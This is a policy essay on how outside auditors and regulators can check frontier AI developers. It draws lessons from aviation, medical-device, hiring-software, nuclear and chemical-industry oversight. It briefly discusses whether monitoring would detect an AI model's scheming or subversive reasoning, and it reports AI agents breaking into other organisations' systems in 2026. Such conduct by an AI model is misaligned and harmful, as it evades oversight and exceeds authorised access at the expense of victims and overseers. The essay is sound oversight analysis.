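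Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), published in October, contains the claim that subversive reasoning "would be detected". By November, the claim was that such reasoning would be "detectable". An auditor can test the October version by mixing known examples of subversive reasoning into ordinary records and counting how many of them OpenAI's monitoring flags. The November version could be true even if nobody read the records, as long as a careful reader with unlimited time would spot the reasoning. The change in wording may just be loose drafting, because OpenAI also says that Apollo will assess whether its safeguards would detect such behaviour. Both versions cover only reasoning that the model writes out in a form people can read.

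So evidence could refute some part of each claim. But OpenAI's one-line versions of the claims have no thresholds or expiry dates, and how well an audit can test them will depend largely on how precisely Apollo defines them in its reports.

### How much the auditor takes on trust

An auditor who spent six months in a company's records deserves much more belief than one who spent three weeks with its publicity department, even if both tested the same claim. Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels in January 2026 so that an auditor can state which kind of audit it did. The costs and dates in the table are their own estimates, which they call very uncertain.

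| Level | What the auditor verifies | What it takes on trust | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | How one system behaves in the auditor's own tests, and what the company's documents say | Most of what the company says about itself | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| 2, moderate | Samples of logs and decision records, a selection of the company's own tests, and whether the model tested is the one in use | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving it | About $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
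| 3, high | Any system, decision or major training run, over several years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Everything down to the hardware, on the assumption that the company may be cheating | That nobody has found a wholly new way to cheat, and that well-studied cryptography is sound | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

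A level measures confidence in the conclusion, whatever the conclusion is. An auditor could establish at level 3 that a company's safeguards are terrible.

At level 1, Northgate's auditor would read the access policy, interview the head of security and probably conclude that 12 people could reach the weights. The auditor would miss the backup program, because auditors at this level cannot detect differences between a company's documents and its staff's practice. Brundage and colleagues admit that this would not count as an audit in some other fields. They include it because outsiders still learn more from it than from the company's own word.

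The audit in the worked example, which samples logs and approvals, is roughly what level 2 requires for one narrow claim. A full level 2 audit would also examine the company's wider practices and include interviews with staff in several departments. It could still miss a problem in a system that the auditor did not sample.

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 now as the minimum for every frontier developer, and want those with the most advanced systems to move to level 2 soon. Finding enough people who can do the audits looks much harder than paying for them. A $1 million audit would cost a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold in Illinois about 0.2 per cent of its revenue.

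Levels 3 and 4 need tools and institutions that nobody had built when the paper appeared. To rule out a hidden training run at level 3, an auditor has to account for how the company used its computing power, which is technically difficult. Someone other than the company would have to pay the auditor, and an oversight body would have to receive the unredacted reports. Level 4 adds logs that reveal any tampering and checks that the chips are what they appear to be.

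Auditors also need ways to examine a company's most sensitive systems without exposing its secrets. OpenMined, an organisation that builds privacy software, has tried one such method with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but only on small systems not in commercial use. The 2027 estimates for the upper levels are more a hope than a schedule, because they assumed that significant investment would begin soon.

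### The company's own policy or an outside standard

An auditor also has to decide whether to check the company against its own rules or against a standard that somebody else wrote, because a company can pass one check and fail the other.

Suppose one developer's policy is to review its access log monthly, and it passes its audit because it does all 12 reviews in a year. Another developer fails because its policy is to review the log every day and it misses 15 days out of 365. The second developer reviewed its log 350 times and almost certainly operates more safely, but it gets the worse audit report, so its lawyers will probably advise it to promise less next year.

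That is the main weakness of auditing a company against its own policy, and the Illinois audits will largely do this, because the law has each developer write the framework that the auditor checks. Requiring the first developer to publish its policy helps somewhat, because critics can then complain that a monthly review is too little. But they can do so only if the policy states the interval, and a company that fears a failed audit has a reason to write "regularly" instead.

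An audit against a company's own policy can begin at once and cover practices for which no standard exists. Brundage and colleagues found no universally accepted set of criteria for auditing frontier AI, and none detailed enough to use. Ziosi and her co-authors, who defend California's decision to let developers design their own practices, warn that governments that act too soon risk entrenching policies that do not work. For example, a rule about log reviews written in 2024 might have assumed that only people, and not AI agents, would request access.

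Brundage and colleagues want auditors both to verify the company's claims and to judge its practices against its policies, the law and the best practice in the industry. The audit report should state "Northgate followed its policy" and "Northgate's policy is good enough" as separate conclusions, because a reader who sees only the word "compliant" will tend to assume both. Until usable standards exist, the second conclusion will rest heavily on the auditor's own judgement, which makes it easier for the company to dispute. The auditor should still state it, because an auditor who checks only whether the company followed its policy cannot object to a weak policy that was followed perfectly.

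### When a conclusion expires

Later events cannot change what 12 people could do at Northgate between January and July 2027, but customers can rely on that fact in November 2027 only if nothing important has changed since. If Northgate copies the weights to a third data centre in August, for example, the audit does not cover who can reach them there.

Claims about a model's behaviour go out of date faster than claims about governance. A developer can change what a model does without altering the model itself, by giving it a new tool, loosening a filter or sending some users' questions to a different model. Brundage and colleagues say that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks. A yearly audit cannot keep up, so they propose checking each thing as often as it is likely to change. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, and would separately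 review each new release or serious incident. Software would monitor the model's everyday behaviour continuously and raise an alert when it strayed from what the auditor had approved.

Under their scheme, a material change would suspend or downgrade the conclusion until somebody had reviewed it. Similarly, an aviation organisation that no longer fits the terms of its approval must apply to amend it. But AI developers have no agreed definition of a material change. A company that updated its chatbot weekly would never have a valid audit if every adjustment counted, yet it could remove half its filters and keep its certificate if only a new model counted. It makes sense to define the term in the claim itself, as Northgate did when it listed the three changes that would void its statement.

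Dating the conclusion is an easier precaution. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* includes the date in its title. It assesses companies rather than single models, and METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, without waiting for the next public release.

A reassuring audit finding should lapse when the system changes, but a damaging one should stand, marked with the company's reply, until an outsider has tested the repair. If any change to a model also voided damaging findings, a developer could clear them from the record by announcing a repair. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found problems when it tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said that it had then fixed the problems, but the institute could not verify the final configuration.

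## What a small regulator can delegate and what it must keep

Regulators delegate checks mainly because they are short of staff. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, has roughly 400 certification engineers, while Boeing has at least 40,000 engineers, according to View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*. Boeing's engineers also know their aircraft better than an official could, and airlines do not want to wait for their planes until an inspector is free. An AI regulator has the same reasons to delegate and less time, because developers replace their leading models every few months.

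The FAA authorises some Boeing employees to act on the agency's behalf. The EU lets private certifiers, whom the manufacturer picks and pays, approve medical devices. A regulator can also hire outside experts and tell them what to examine, as the European Commission's AI Office may do with AI models. A company's employees know the most but may risk their careers by objecting, while a private certifier risks only losing a client. Experts hired by the regulator face neither risk, but someone at the regulator must know enough to instruct them and understand their findings.

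### The FAA and Boeing

The FAA has relied on delegates for more than 50 years. Under its current programme, which dates from 2005, a manufacturer runs a unit of employees who check designs and finished aircraft for the FAA. The agency meant to leave routine, low-risk designs to these units and examine new or safety-critical ones itself. But in many instances delegates came to do more than 90 per cent of the certification work, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

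The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in some situations. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically and relied on a single sensor. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. False sensor readings triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

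The FAA had the authority to examine any part of the design itself. But its Boeing oversight office had only 47 employees, as World of Aviation reported, and the Department of Transportation's inspector general found in 2021 that the FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of the MCAS software until after the first crash. Boeing had also withheld the result of a simulator test in which the software activated wrongly and one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond, an outcome he judged catastrophic.

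The House committee found that some of Boeing's delegates had raised safety issues inside the company without passing them on to the FAA, which had never required them to. In an internal Boeing survey in November 2016, four months before the FAA certified the aircraft, 39 per cent of delegates said they had experienced "undue pressure". The FAA already had reason to worry, because a year earlier it had made Boeing agree that the two most senior people in the unit would not advocate for the company.

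More independent delegates might still have approved the 737 MAX. The Department of Transportation OIG found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, and that the FAA's guidance did not adequately cover new technology in an old design. The FAA also did not always do better with the decisions it kept. According to the House committee, its senior managers sided with Boeing against the agency's own technical experts over a rudder cable on the 737 MAX and lightning protection on the 787.

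Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, and the FAA approves the members of each manufacturer's unit. The Act penalises supervisors who interfere with delegates. Before it delegates certain critical decisions, the FAA must also check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. The inspector general recommended that the FAA update the rule on changes to existing designs, and still lists that recommendation as open.

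In 2019 the FAA took back from Boeing the job of issuing the final certificate that a newly built 737 MAX is safe to fly, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787. FAA inspectors had been signing the certificate for every new MAX, yet in January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. The bolts that should have held the panel were missing because of a mistake on the production line, before the final certification step, and the cabin wall hid their absence from anyone looking at the finished plane. The FAA later sought $3.1 million in fines from Boeing over this and other alleged violations, according to Fortune (2025).

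The FAA had tried to return the job of issuing certificates to Boeing in August 2023. View from the Wing reports that the inspector general found no objective criteria behind the plan, and that the case for the 787 was based on three inspections. The next attempt, which was better designed, began on 29 September 2025, with the FAA and Boeing issuing certificates for some aircraft in alternate weeks. The FAA (2026) found comparable production quality in both sets of weeks over eight months, and returned the job to Boeing in full from 20 July 2026.

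Comparing two checkers on the same production line is a sensible way to decide whether to trust a delegate. But Boeing knew which side was checking each week, and similar results could mean that both sides missed the same faults. A better argument for the change is that FAA inspectors can now spend more time on earlier stages of manufacturing, where the Alaska Airlines fault arose. Boeing still cannot approve a new design alone. The FAA cleared the 737 MAX 10 for airlines in October 2026 after thousands of hours of test flights, according to OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026).

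### TÜV Rheinland and PIP

European governments designate private companies, called notified bodies, to certify the riskier medical devices, and do not usually approve devices themselves. The German company TÜV Rheinland was the notified body for Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. It assessed PIP's quality system and visited the factory from time to time, but announced the visits in advance.

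PIP had approval for implants filled with a medical-grade gel, but it filled many of them with cheaper industrial silicone. Its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told French police that he had ordered staff to hide the truth from TÜV Rheinland. French officials had the power to inspect the factory, but they had little reason to use it while the product had a valid certificate. In March 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures, the French medicines agency sent its own inspectors, who found the industrial silicone. By then, hundreds of thousands of women worldwide had PIP implants.

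One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV Rheinland in Germany for €40,000. She argued that the company would have discovered the fraud by checking PIP's invoices and delivery notes. An invented example shows why that is plausible. A factory that makes 100,000 implants a year with 300 grams of gel in each needs 30 tonnes of gel. If its invoices show purchases of only five tonnes of the approved gel, most of the implants must contain something else, even if the quality manual is in order.

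The German court asked the EU's Court of Justice what the law required of a certifier, or "notified body". In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the judges ruled that a certifier had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The judges left national law to decide when a certifier owes patients damages.

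That rule did little about certifiers that avoided looking for problems, since the duty to investigate began only when evidence turned up. It also rewarded manufacturers that hid problems well. The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, now requires notified bodies to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test samples of the product.

In France, a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, but an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that judgment in 2015. France's highest civil court overturned the reversal in 2018 and sent the case to the Paris Court of Appeal, which found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021, 11 years after the French inspectors' visit. Damages may make other certifiers more careful, but a regulator that relied on lawsuits to identify careless certifiers would find them far too late.

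### New York City and hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 delegated more than the city probably intended. Since July 2023, an employer that uses certain software to screen job applicants has had to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and tell applicants about the software. The auditor compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and races. If the software selects 50 of every 100 men and 35 of every 100 women, the "impact ratio" for women is 35 divided by 50, or 0.7. Under a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply.

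The law applies only if the software replaces human judgement or "substantially" assists it, and the employer decides whether it does. Two employers could use the same program and reach opposite answers because one gives the program's score more weight.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents in the autumn of 2023. The students searched as a job applicant might, spending up to half an hour on each website. The researchers found 18 employers that had posted an audit and 13 that had posted a notice to applicants. Only 14 of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York had posted an audit.

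This does not prove that the other 373 employers broke the law. Some may have used no such software, and others may have decided the law did not cover theirs. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law. When they asked employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law did not apply to them. The sample mostly covered employers that hire Cornell graduates, so the rate may differ elsewhere. But the law seems to have produced few audits across the city. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) found only 44 public audit reports by early November 2024.

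The published results were also suspiciously good. Wright and colleagues found that only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many tools, perhaps most, fell below 0.8. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. An employer may well prefer a city fine of up to $1,500 a day to publishing evidence that a rejected applicant could use in court.

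New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection was supposed to enforce Local Law 144, the city's AI hiring law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, judged its enforcement "ineffective". The department relied on complaints, but 75 per cent of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

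The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, some involving doubts about the auditors' independence and their data. City officials had not used their own enforcement workbook or asked the city's technology office for help. They had taken the 32 companies from lists published by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union. Every company on those lists had posted an audit, so the review could not catch an employer that had posted nothing.

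The department replied that it lacked resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It was unlikely to see such evidence, because most complaints were misdirected and few applicants knew that software had screened them. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised better training, tracking and technical advice. According to Timko and Schmidt, it refused to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations that did not depend on complaints, or to investigate fully the violations the Comptroller had found.

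### Five jobs that stay with the regulator

A regulator needs its own list of the companies that the law covers. For frontier AI, coverage depends on how much computing power a developer used in training and, in Illinois, on its revenue. The developer knows how much computing power it used, but outsiders can only estimate it. Ziosi and her co-authors count the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape California's oversight for years. A simple precaution would be to require every company that might qualify, including those that consider themselves exempt, to sign a statement of whether the law covers it and provide the supporting figures. Under such a rule, New York's 23 employers would have had to explain themselves to the city, and a false explanation could itself have been an offence.

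The regulator must also set the pass mark itself, because that determines how much risk the public will bear and how much the company must spend to reduce it. Outsiders can draft the technical tests. New York set no pass mark. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the city's rules also left it largely to auditors or standards bodies to decide how to get access to an algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two honest auditors could therefore examine the same program and publish results that nobody could compare.

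Somebody at the regulator has to read the audit reports and be able to disagree with them. The city and the Comptroller reviewed the same published audits, but the city found one problem and the Comptroller found 17. The city therefore didn't need secret data to find more problems, and its technology office could have helped. But officials may never ask for such help if questioning the reports isn't their responsibility.

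Reading PIP's paperwork would not have exposed the company, because it described the approved gel. French inspectors discovered the fraud in one visit, after TÜV Rheinland had missed it for years. The regulator therefore always has to repeat some checks itself, or have a different body do so, and it must not let the company choose which checks are repeated. How many to repeat depends on how often auditors get things wrong and on the penalty for being caught.

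Finally, the regulator must be able to dismiss a delegate. The FAA could take the final certificates away from Boeing because it had inspectors who could issue them instead. An AI regulator that depended on three fully booked audit firms would have to tolerate a bad auditor or leave that auditor's clients unaudited. Even a small team of the regulator's own testers makes the threat of dismissal more believable, because the team can cover the most important work until another firm takes over. The regulator should also decide in advance what a dismissed delegate must do to return, which FAA officials had not done in 2023.

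### State testers or licensed private auditors

If a regulator has to employ people who can criticise an audit and repeat parts of it, those people could probably do some audits themselves. This is a good argument for state testing, and it is stronger for frontier AI than for aviation. The FAA needs delegates partly because Boeing builds planes every day, whereas only a handful of companies train frontier models. If an audit that samples a developer's internal records cost, say, $1 million, a government could audit ten developers once a year for $10 million. Britain already spends several times that on its AI Security Institute.

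State testers also have no client to lose. They can hold the security clearances needed to test whether a model helps with nuclear weapons, and a government can give them legal power to enter a developer's premises without its consent. Specialists are scarce, so six competing audit firms might each lack a biologist, while one state laboratory could employ the two or three available.

Supporters of licensed private auditors can reply that even with $10 million, a government cannot hire people who won't accept a civil-service salary. Developers pay far more than governments do, and a new administration can freeze hiring or close a team. A private firm can raise its pay when demand grows. Having several auditors also protects against a shared blind spot. When the FAA misunderstood MCAS, no other American body was responsible for catching the error. With several audit firms, one can expose another's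 mistakes.

A state can also be close to the industry, as the FAA's managers were when they took Boeing's side against their own engineers. A government that hopes its AI companies will beat foreign ones has a motive to go easy on them, and it can hardly revoke its own authority to audit. Brundage and colleagues, who favour private auditors, propose an "auditor of auditors" to oversee them, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the non-profit that inspects the auditors of American listed companies. The government would give final approval to its standards, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

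The disagreement is largely about whether a government can hire the people it needs. Britain has shown that one can, at least for a few years. Where a government can hire them, tests of the most dangerous capabilities seem better left to the state, because these tests are few and involve secrets that few people should see. Checking whether a company held its safety reviews and kept its logs takes more hours and requires less secrecy, so licensed firms could do most of that work.

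Whatever mix of the state and private models it chooses, the government should hire its own specialists before it issues many licences. New York created a market for auditors first and left judging them to officials who found one problem in 32 reviews. Specialists are as necessary in the private model as in the state model, though the private model needs fewer of them.

### The EU AI Office and a state agency with no AI staff

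The EU's AI Act avoids several of these problems. Under Article 92, the Commission, acting through its AI Office, can evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate a systemic risk, or to check compliance when the developer's information is insufficient. The Office can demand access to the model and appoint independent experts to do the work. Because the Office chooses and instructs these experts, they don't need to please the developer to be hired again.

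The Office can also find out whom the law covers more easily than New York City could. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the Act's computing threshold, and the Commission can designate a model that the developer has not declared. Developers still calculate how much computing they used, so the Office needs somebody who can recognise an implausible figure.

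The Office's supply of experts may be a bigger difficulty. METR, which already advises the Office, relies on developers' goodwill for access to their systems. If the Office appointed METR to evaluate an Anthropic model, METR's staff would be judging a company that could end their voluntary access to its internal systems. They might still do it well, but the Office would need its own specialist, or a second outside team, to tell whether they had. An outside expert can run every test, but officials still have to decide whether the result means that a developer broke the law.

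A new state agency starts further back. Imagine one that has lawyers and emergency planners but nobody who has ever tested an AI model. It could divide the work like this:

| Job | What the agency's own staff must do | What outsiders can do |
|---|---|---|
| Know who is covered | Collect a signed answer from every company that might qualify | Estimate the size of training runs from public information |
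| Set the criterion | Decide what counts as failure | Draft and try out the technical tests |
| Read the reports | Question the auditor about each report and follow up the answers | Advise on specialist subjects such as biology |
| Repeat some checks | Choose which ones, without warning the developer | Carry out the tests |
| Remove a delegate | Make the decision and arrange a replacement | Supply evidence and take over the work |

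The work in the middle column needs only a small staff. Suppose that eight developers each send in one report a year and that two specialists spend three weeks on each report. That takes 48 weeks of work, or about one person's working year. Repeating part of two audits, with four people working for four weeks on each, would add 32 weeks. Two full-time specialists could cover the total of 80 weeks, although the agency would have to borrow people for subjects that neither of them knew. These numbers are invented, and a serious incident would add to the work, but the task is much smaller than auditing eight companies from scratch.

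Hiring two specialists would not be enough in Illinois. They could not question an auditor about a passage the developer had redacted from the state's copy, and the state does not license auditors, so it cannot revoke a careless auditor's licence. But under the Act, large developers start contributing to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency's costs a year before the audit duty begins, which gives the agency time to recruit somebody who can read the first report.

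## When the industry checks itself

A government that cannot hire even two specialists may leave the checking to the companies. The companies have some reason to do it well, because an accident at the most careless one damages them all when the public can't tell them apart. But looking careful takes less effort than being careful and may protect a company's reputation nearly as well. The American nuclear and chemical industries each began to police themselves after a disaster, and the nuclear industry gave its inspectors far more power.

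### Nuclear operators inspecting each other

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted down. The utilities that ran America's nuclear plants responded by creating the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they fund. Membership is voluntary, but every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs (Camacho, 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*).

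INPO monitors each plant's operating data and visits the site periodically. Its teams include staff on loan from other utilities, who know from their own plants where to look. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, mentions briefings for the chief executive, numerical grades, "tough language" and follow-up in his slides on why INPO works. Ho Nieh, who chairs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, told Camacho that the process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

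The public does not see a plant's grade, but the rest of the industry does. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's book on INPO, describes a yearly meeting at which INPO's president showed the chief executives how each utility had done, by name. Slides from CSIS, a Washington think tank, put attendance at the annual conference at 100 per cent. The executive with the worst plant therefore has to face colleagues whose businesses it endangers.

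He may also pay more for insurance. Camacho reports that insurers consult INPO's standards when they decide whether to cover a reactor and at what price. Jack Devanney, a blogger who thinks much less of the NRC than of INPO, writes that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. He also points out that under the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on nuclear liability, the plants in effect insure one another, because if an accident at one plant costs enough, the utilities that own the others have to help pay the victims.

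The nuclear industry checks itself under a regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), that can close a plant. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) records that the industry's own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), had twice shown the NRC its private assessment of a member. The NRC could then inspect for itself, and in one case it ordered a shutdown.

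INPO's record looks good, but it is hard to tell how much of it is due to INPO. According to Camacho, the United States has had no nuclear accident since 1979, and research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1998 linked INPO's work to fewer unexpected shutdowns. The NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, though, and since every utility joined INPO, there are no non-members for comparison. INPO's inspections also failed to catch damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's steel lid.

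### Responsible Care

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990 only 14 per cent of Americans had a favourable opinion of the chemical industry, down from 30 per cent in 1980. The industry's own polls found that people did not distinguish one chemical company from another unless they lived within a few miles of a plant. The main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, launched the Responsible Care programme in October 1989 and made participation a condition of membership.

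Members adopted ten principles and more than 100 management practices. These mostly specified procedures for a company to set up and let it choose its own targets. One practice required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount, and King and Lenox note that a company could meet it by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association, whose approach one of its board members described as "velvet glove, but no iron fist", required no outside check and had never expelled a member for falling short.

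King and Lenox tested whether members of the programme cut pollution faster than other chemical companies, using the toxic emissions reports that American law had required from factories since 1987. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. 130 of the firms were in the programme in 1990, and 160 by 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Then they estimated how much pollution a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, scored each plant on how far it was above or below that amount, and followed the scores from year to year.

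The firms that joined tended to pollute more than others in the same line of business, and afterwards they improved more slowly than non-members. The industry's total emissions, weighted for toxicity, fell by nearly half over the decade, but the improvement sped up after 1990 mostly among non-members. The firm-level estimates imply that non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points and members' by about 2. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have done more to improve the companies that stayed out, by drawing attention to them.

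The evidence that members did worse is not very strong. When King and Lenox controlled for every lasting difference between firms, the gap in relative improvement was no longer statistically significant. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. King and Lenox are more confident that the programme did not speed up members' improvement. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) used data from a longer period, 1988 to 2001, and a different method of accounting for the kind of firm that joins. It also found that members' plants did worse on pollution.

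The programme did help companies' reputations. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that an accident at one chemical company harmed the others more after the industry's crisis, and less once Responsible Care existed. A company could therefore benefit from joining even if it changed nothing at its plants. King and Lenox call this a "smoke screen". Good and bad companies could all point to the same code, whereas without a common programme each would have answered public pressure in its own way, and outsiders could have learned something from the differences.

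Accidents may be an exception. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and found that the programme reduced accidents. One plausible reason is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and makes the news, while slightly higher emissions do neither. If so, members made changes they already had selfish reasons to make, and needed the programme mainly to learn how.

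### What certification added

The obvious remedy for critics was to send in outsiders. In 2002 the industry answered new criticism by saying it had modernised its codes and added third-party verification of security, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005 every member also had to have an accredited auditing firm certify its management system, and to renew the certificate every three years.

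*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) compared members' plants with others before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. On average, certification had no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 plants over the same period and found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents.

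According to an early draft of the emissions study (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), the auditors checked that a company had a system for setting and pursuing environmental goals, but not whether it emitted less than it used to or less than its competitors. By 2002, government rules covered 75 per cent of the programme's original activities, up from 13 per cent in 1988, so much of what an auditor might have demanded was already compulsory for both members and non-members.

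Outside certification has had better results elsewhere. Vidovic and colleagues cite two careful studies of ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, in which certified plants cut pollution more than uncertified ones. Responsible Care modelled its certification on ISO 14001, which makes the difference in results harder to explain. It may be that plants that choose ISO 14001 already want to improve, whereas from 2005 every member of the chemical association had to be certified to stay in it.

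### Why INPO had more power over its members

The chemical and nuclear industries both feared that one company's accident would ruin the rest, so a shared reputation was not enough to make self-regulation work. King and Lenox argue that it can even misdirect an industry association. Fishermen who overfish a bay run out of fish whatever the public thinks of them, but chemical companies were protecting public opinion, which they could improve by advertising as well as by polluting less. Nuclear operators worry about public opinion too, but they also share the cost of a large accident.

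INPO could also identify the plants that were doing badly. An inspector's grade lets a chief executive compare his plant with others, and he can't easily dismiss it when the inspectors include people who run similar plants. Responsible Care, by contrast, collected companies' reports on themselves. The association held thousands of meetings where good performers could press bad ones to improve, but they first had to know which companies were performing badly.

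A utility that ignored a bad grade from INPO faced anger from other utilities, higher insurance premiums and possibly scrutiny from the NRC, so INPO seldom needed to threaten expulsion. The chemical association's only penalty was expulsion, and critics doubted that it would expel anyone. Antitrust law made stronger penalties difficult, because courts are suspicious when competitors agree to punish another competitor.

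The regulator may matter most to whether an industry can check itself. Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", and King and Lenox think INPO may have succeeded because the NRC could punish companies that cheated. King later said, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective schemes rely on pressure from outside the industry and on impartial checks. Bill Reilly, who co-chaired the White House commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, said the commission might propose a body like INPO for offshore drilling, but in addition to strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, 2010).

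INPO also had some luck. It had only 27 members when the NRC counted them in its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, and King and Lenox note that government regulation reduced competition among them. A utility could therefore teach another how to avoid a shutdown without losing customers to it.

The arrival of new companies is now testing INPO. Camacho found that only one of nine start-ups in a federal programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers. An adviser to one of the others, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit because the company did not yet know how the NRC would oversee small reactors. Meanwhile, the NRC plans fewer inspections of existing plants, and its chairman has defended the plan by pointing to the industry's own safety culture. If INPO works partly because companies fear the NRC, it will eventually weaken as the NRC does.

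### Secret grades

People who live beside a nuclear plant cannot look up its INPO grade. They pay for the plant through their electricity bills and would suffer from an accident, yet they must trust that the inspectors were strict and that the utility fixed the problems the inspectors found. Secrecy also protects INPO itself, because if its inspectors became lazy or began to flatter the companies that employ them, outsiders might learn of it only after an accident.

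The usual defense of secrecy is that it makes people more candid. An engineer will admit to a near miss more readily if the admission won't appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit, and inspectors can write bluntly when only the industry will read the report. Ellis counts confidentiality, along with the tough language, among the things that make INPO's members accountable.

That reply is convincing for the details of a near miss but weaker for the grade. It also depends on someone outside the company seeing the report and being able to act on it. INPO's reports go to rival executives with money at stake, and occasionally to the NRC. A secret report that went only to the company it criticised would leave the public equally uninformed and put much less pressure on the company.

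Secrecy also makes it hard to find out whether a scheme works. The law made every factory publish its emissions, whether or not it belonged to Responsible Care, so King and Lenox could show that the scheme had disappointing results. They warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. AI is currently one of them, since no law makes developers publish a comparable yearly count of how often their models misbehave.

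### The White House Accord

Jennifer Nash, who studied trade associations' environmental codes, found that associations police their members only in industries the public considers unsafe or untrustworthy. AI became such an industry in the summer of 2026, when developers' agents broke into other organisations' systems. On 29 September President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

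The accord describes four layers of control, according to the National Law Review. A company monitors its models during training and use for dangers such as help with chemical weapons or unintended hacking. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the problems it finds are fixed. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. Finally, a committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them. The signatories also agree to meet regularly to develop common standards.

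The voluntary accord contains no penalties and names no federal agency to supervise it. It does not specify who counts as independent, what the auditor must test or what the board committee must do about a serious finding, and it does not require anyone to publish anything. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord does not provide for a common auditor or a single testing method.

| Condition | INPO | Responsible Care before certification | White House Accord |
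|---|---|---|---|
| Companies suffer from each other's accidents | Yes, in reputation and in money | Yes, in reputation | Yes, in reputation and through new laws |
| Somebody compares them | Inspectors grade every plant, and other chief executives see the grades | Each company assesses itself | Each company has its own auditor, with no common grade |
| Failure costs them something | Pressure from colleagues, dearer insurance, a report to the regulator | Possible expulsion, never used | Nothing specified |
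| A regulator stands behind the scheme | The NRC, which can close a plant | None with a role in the programme | None named |

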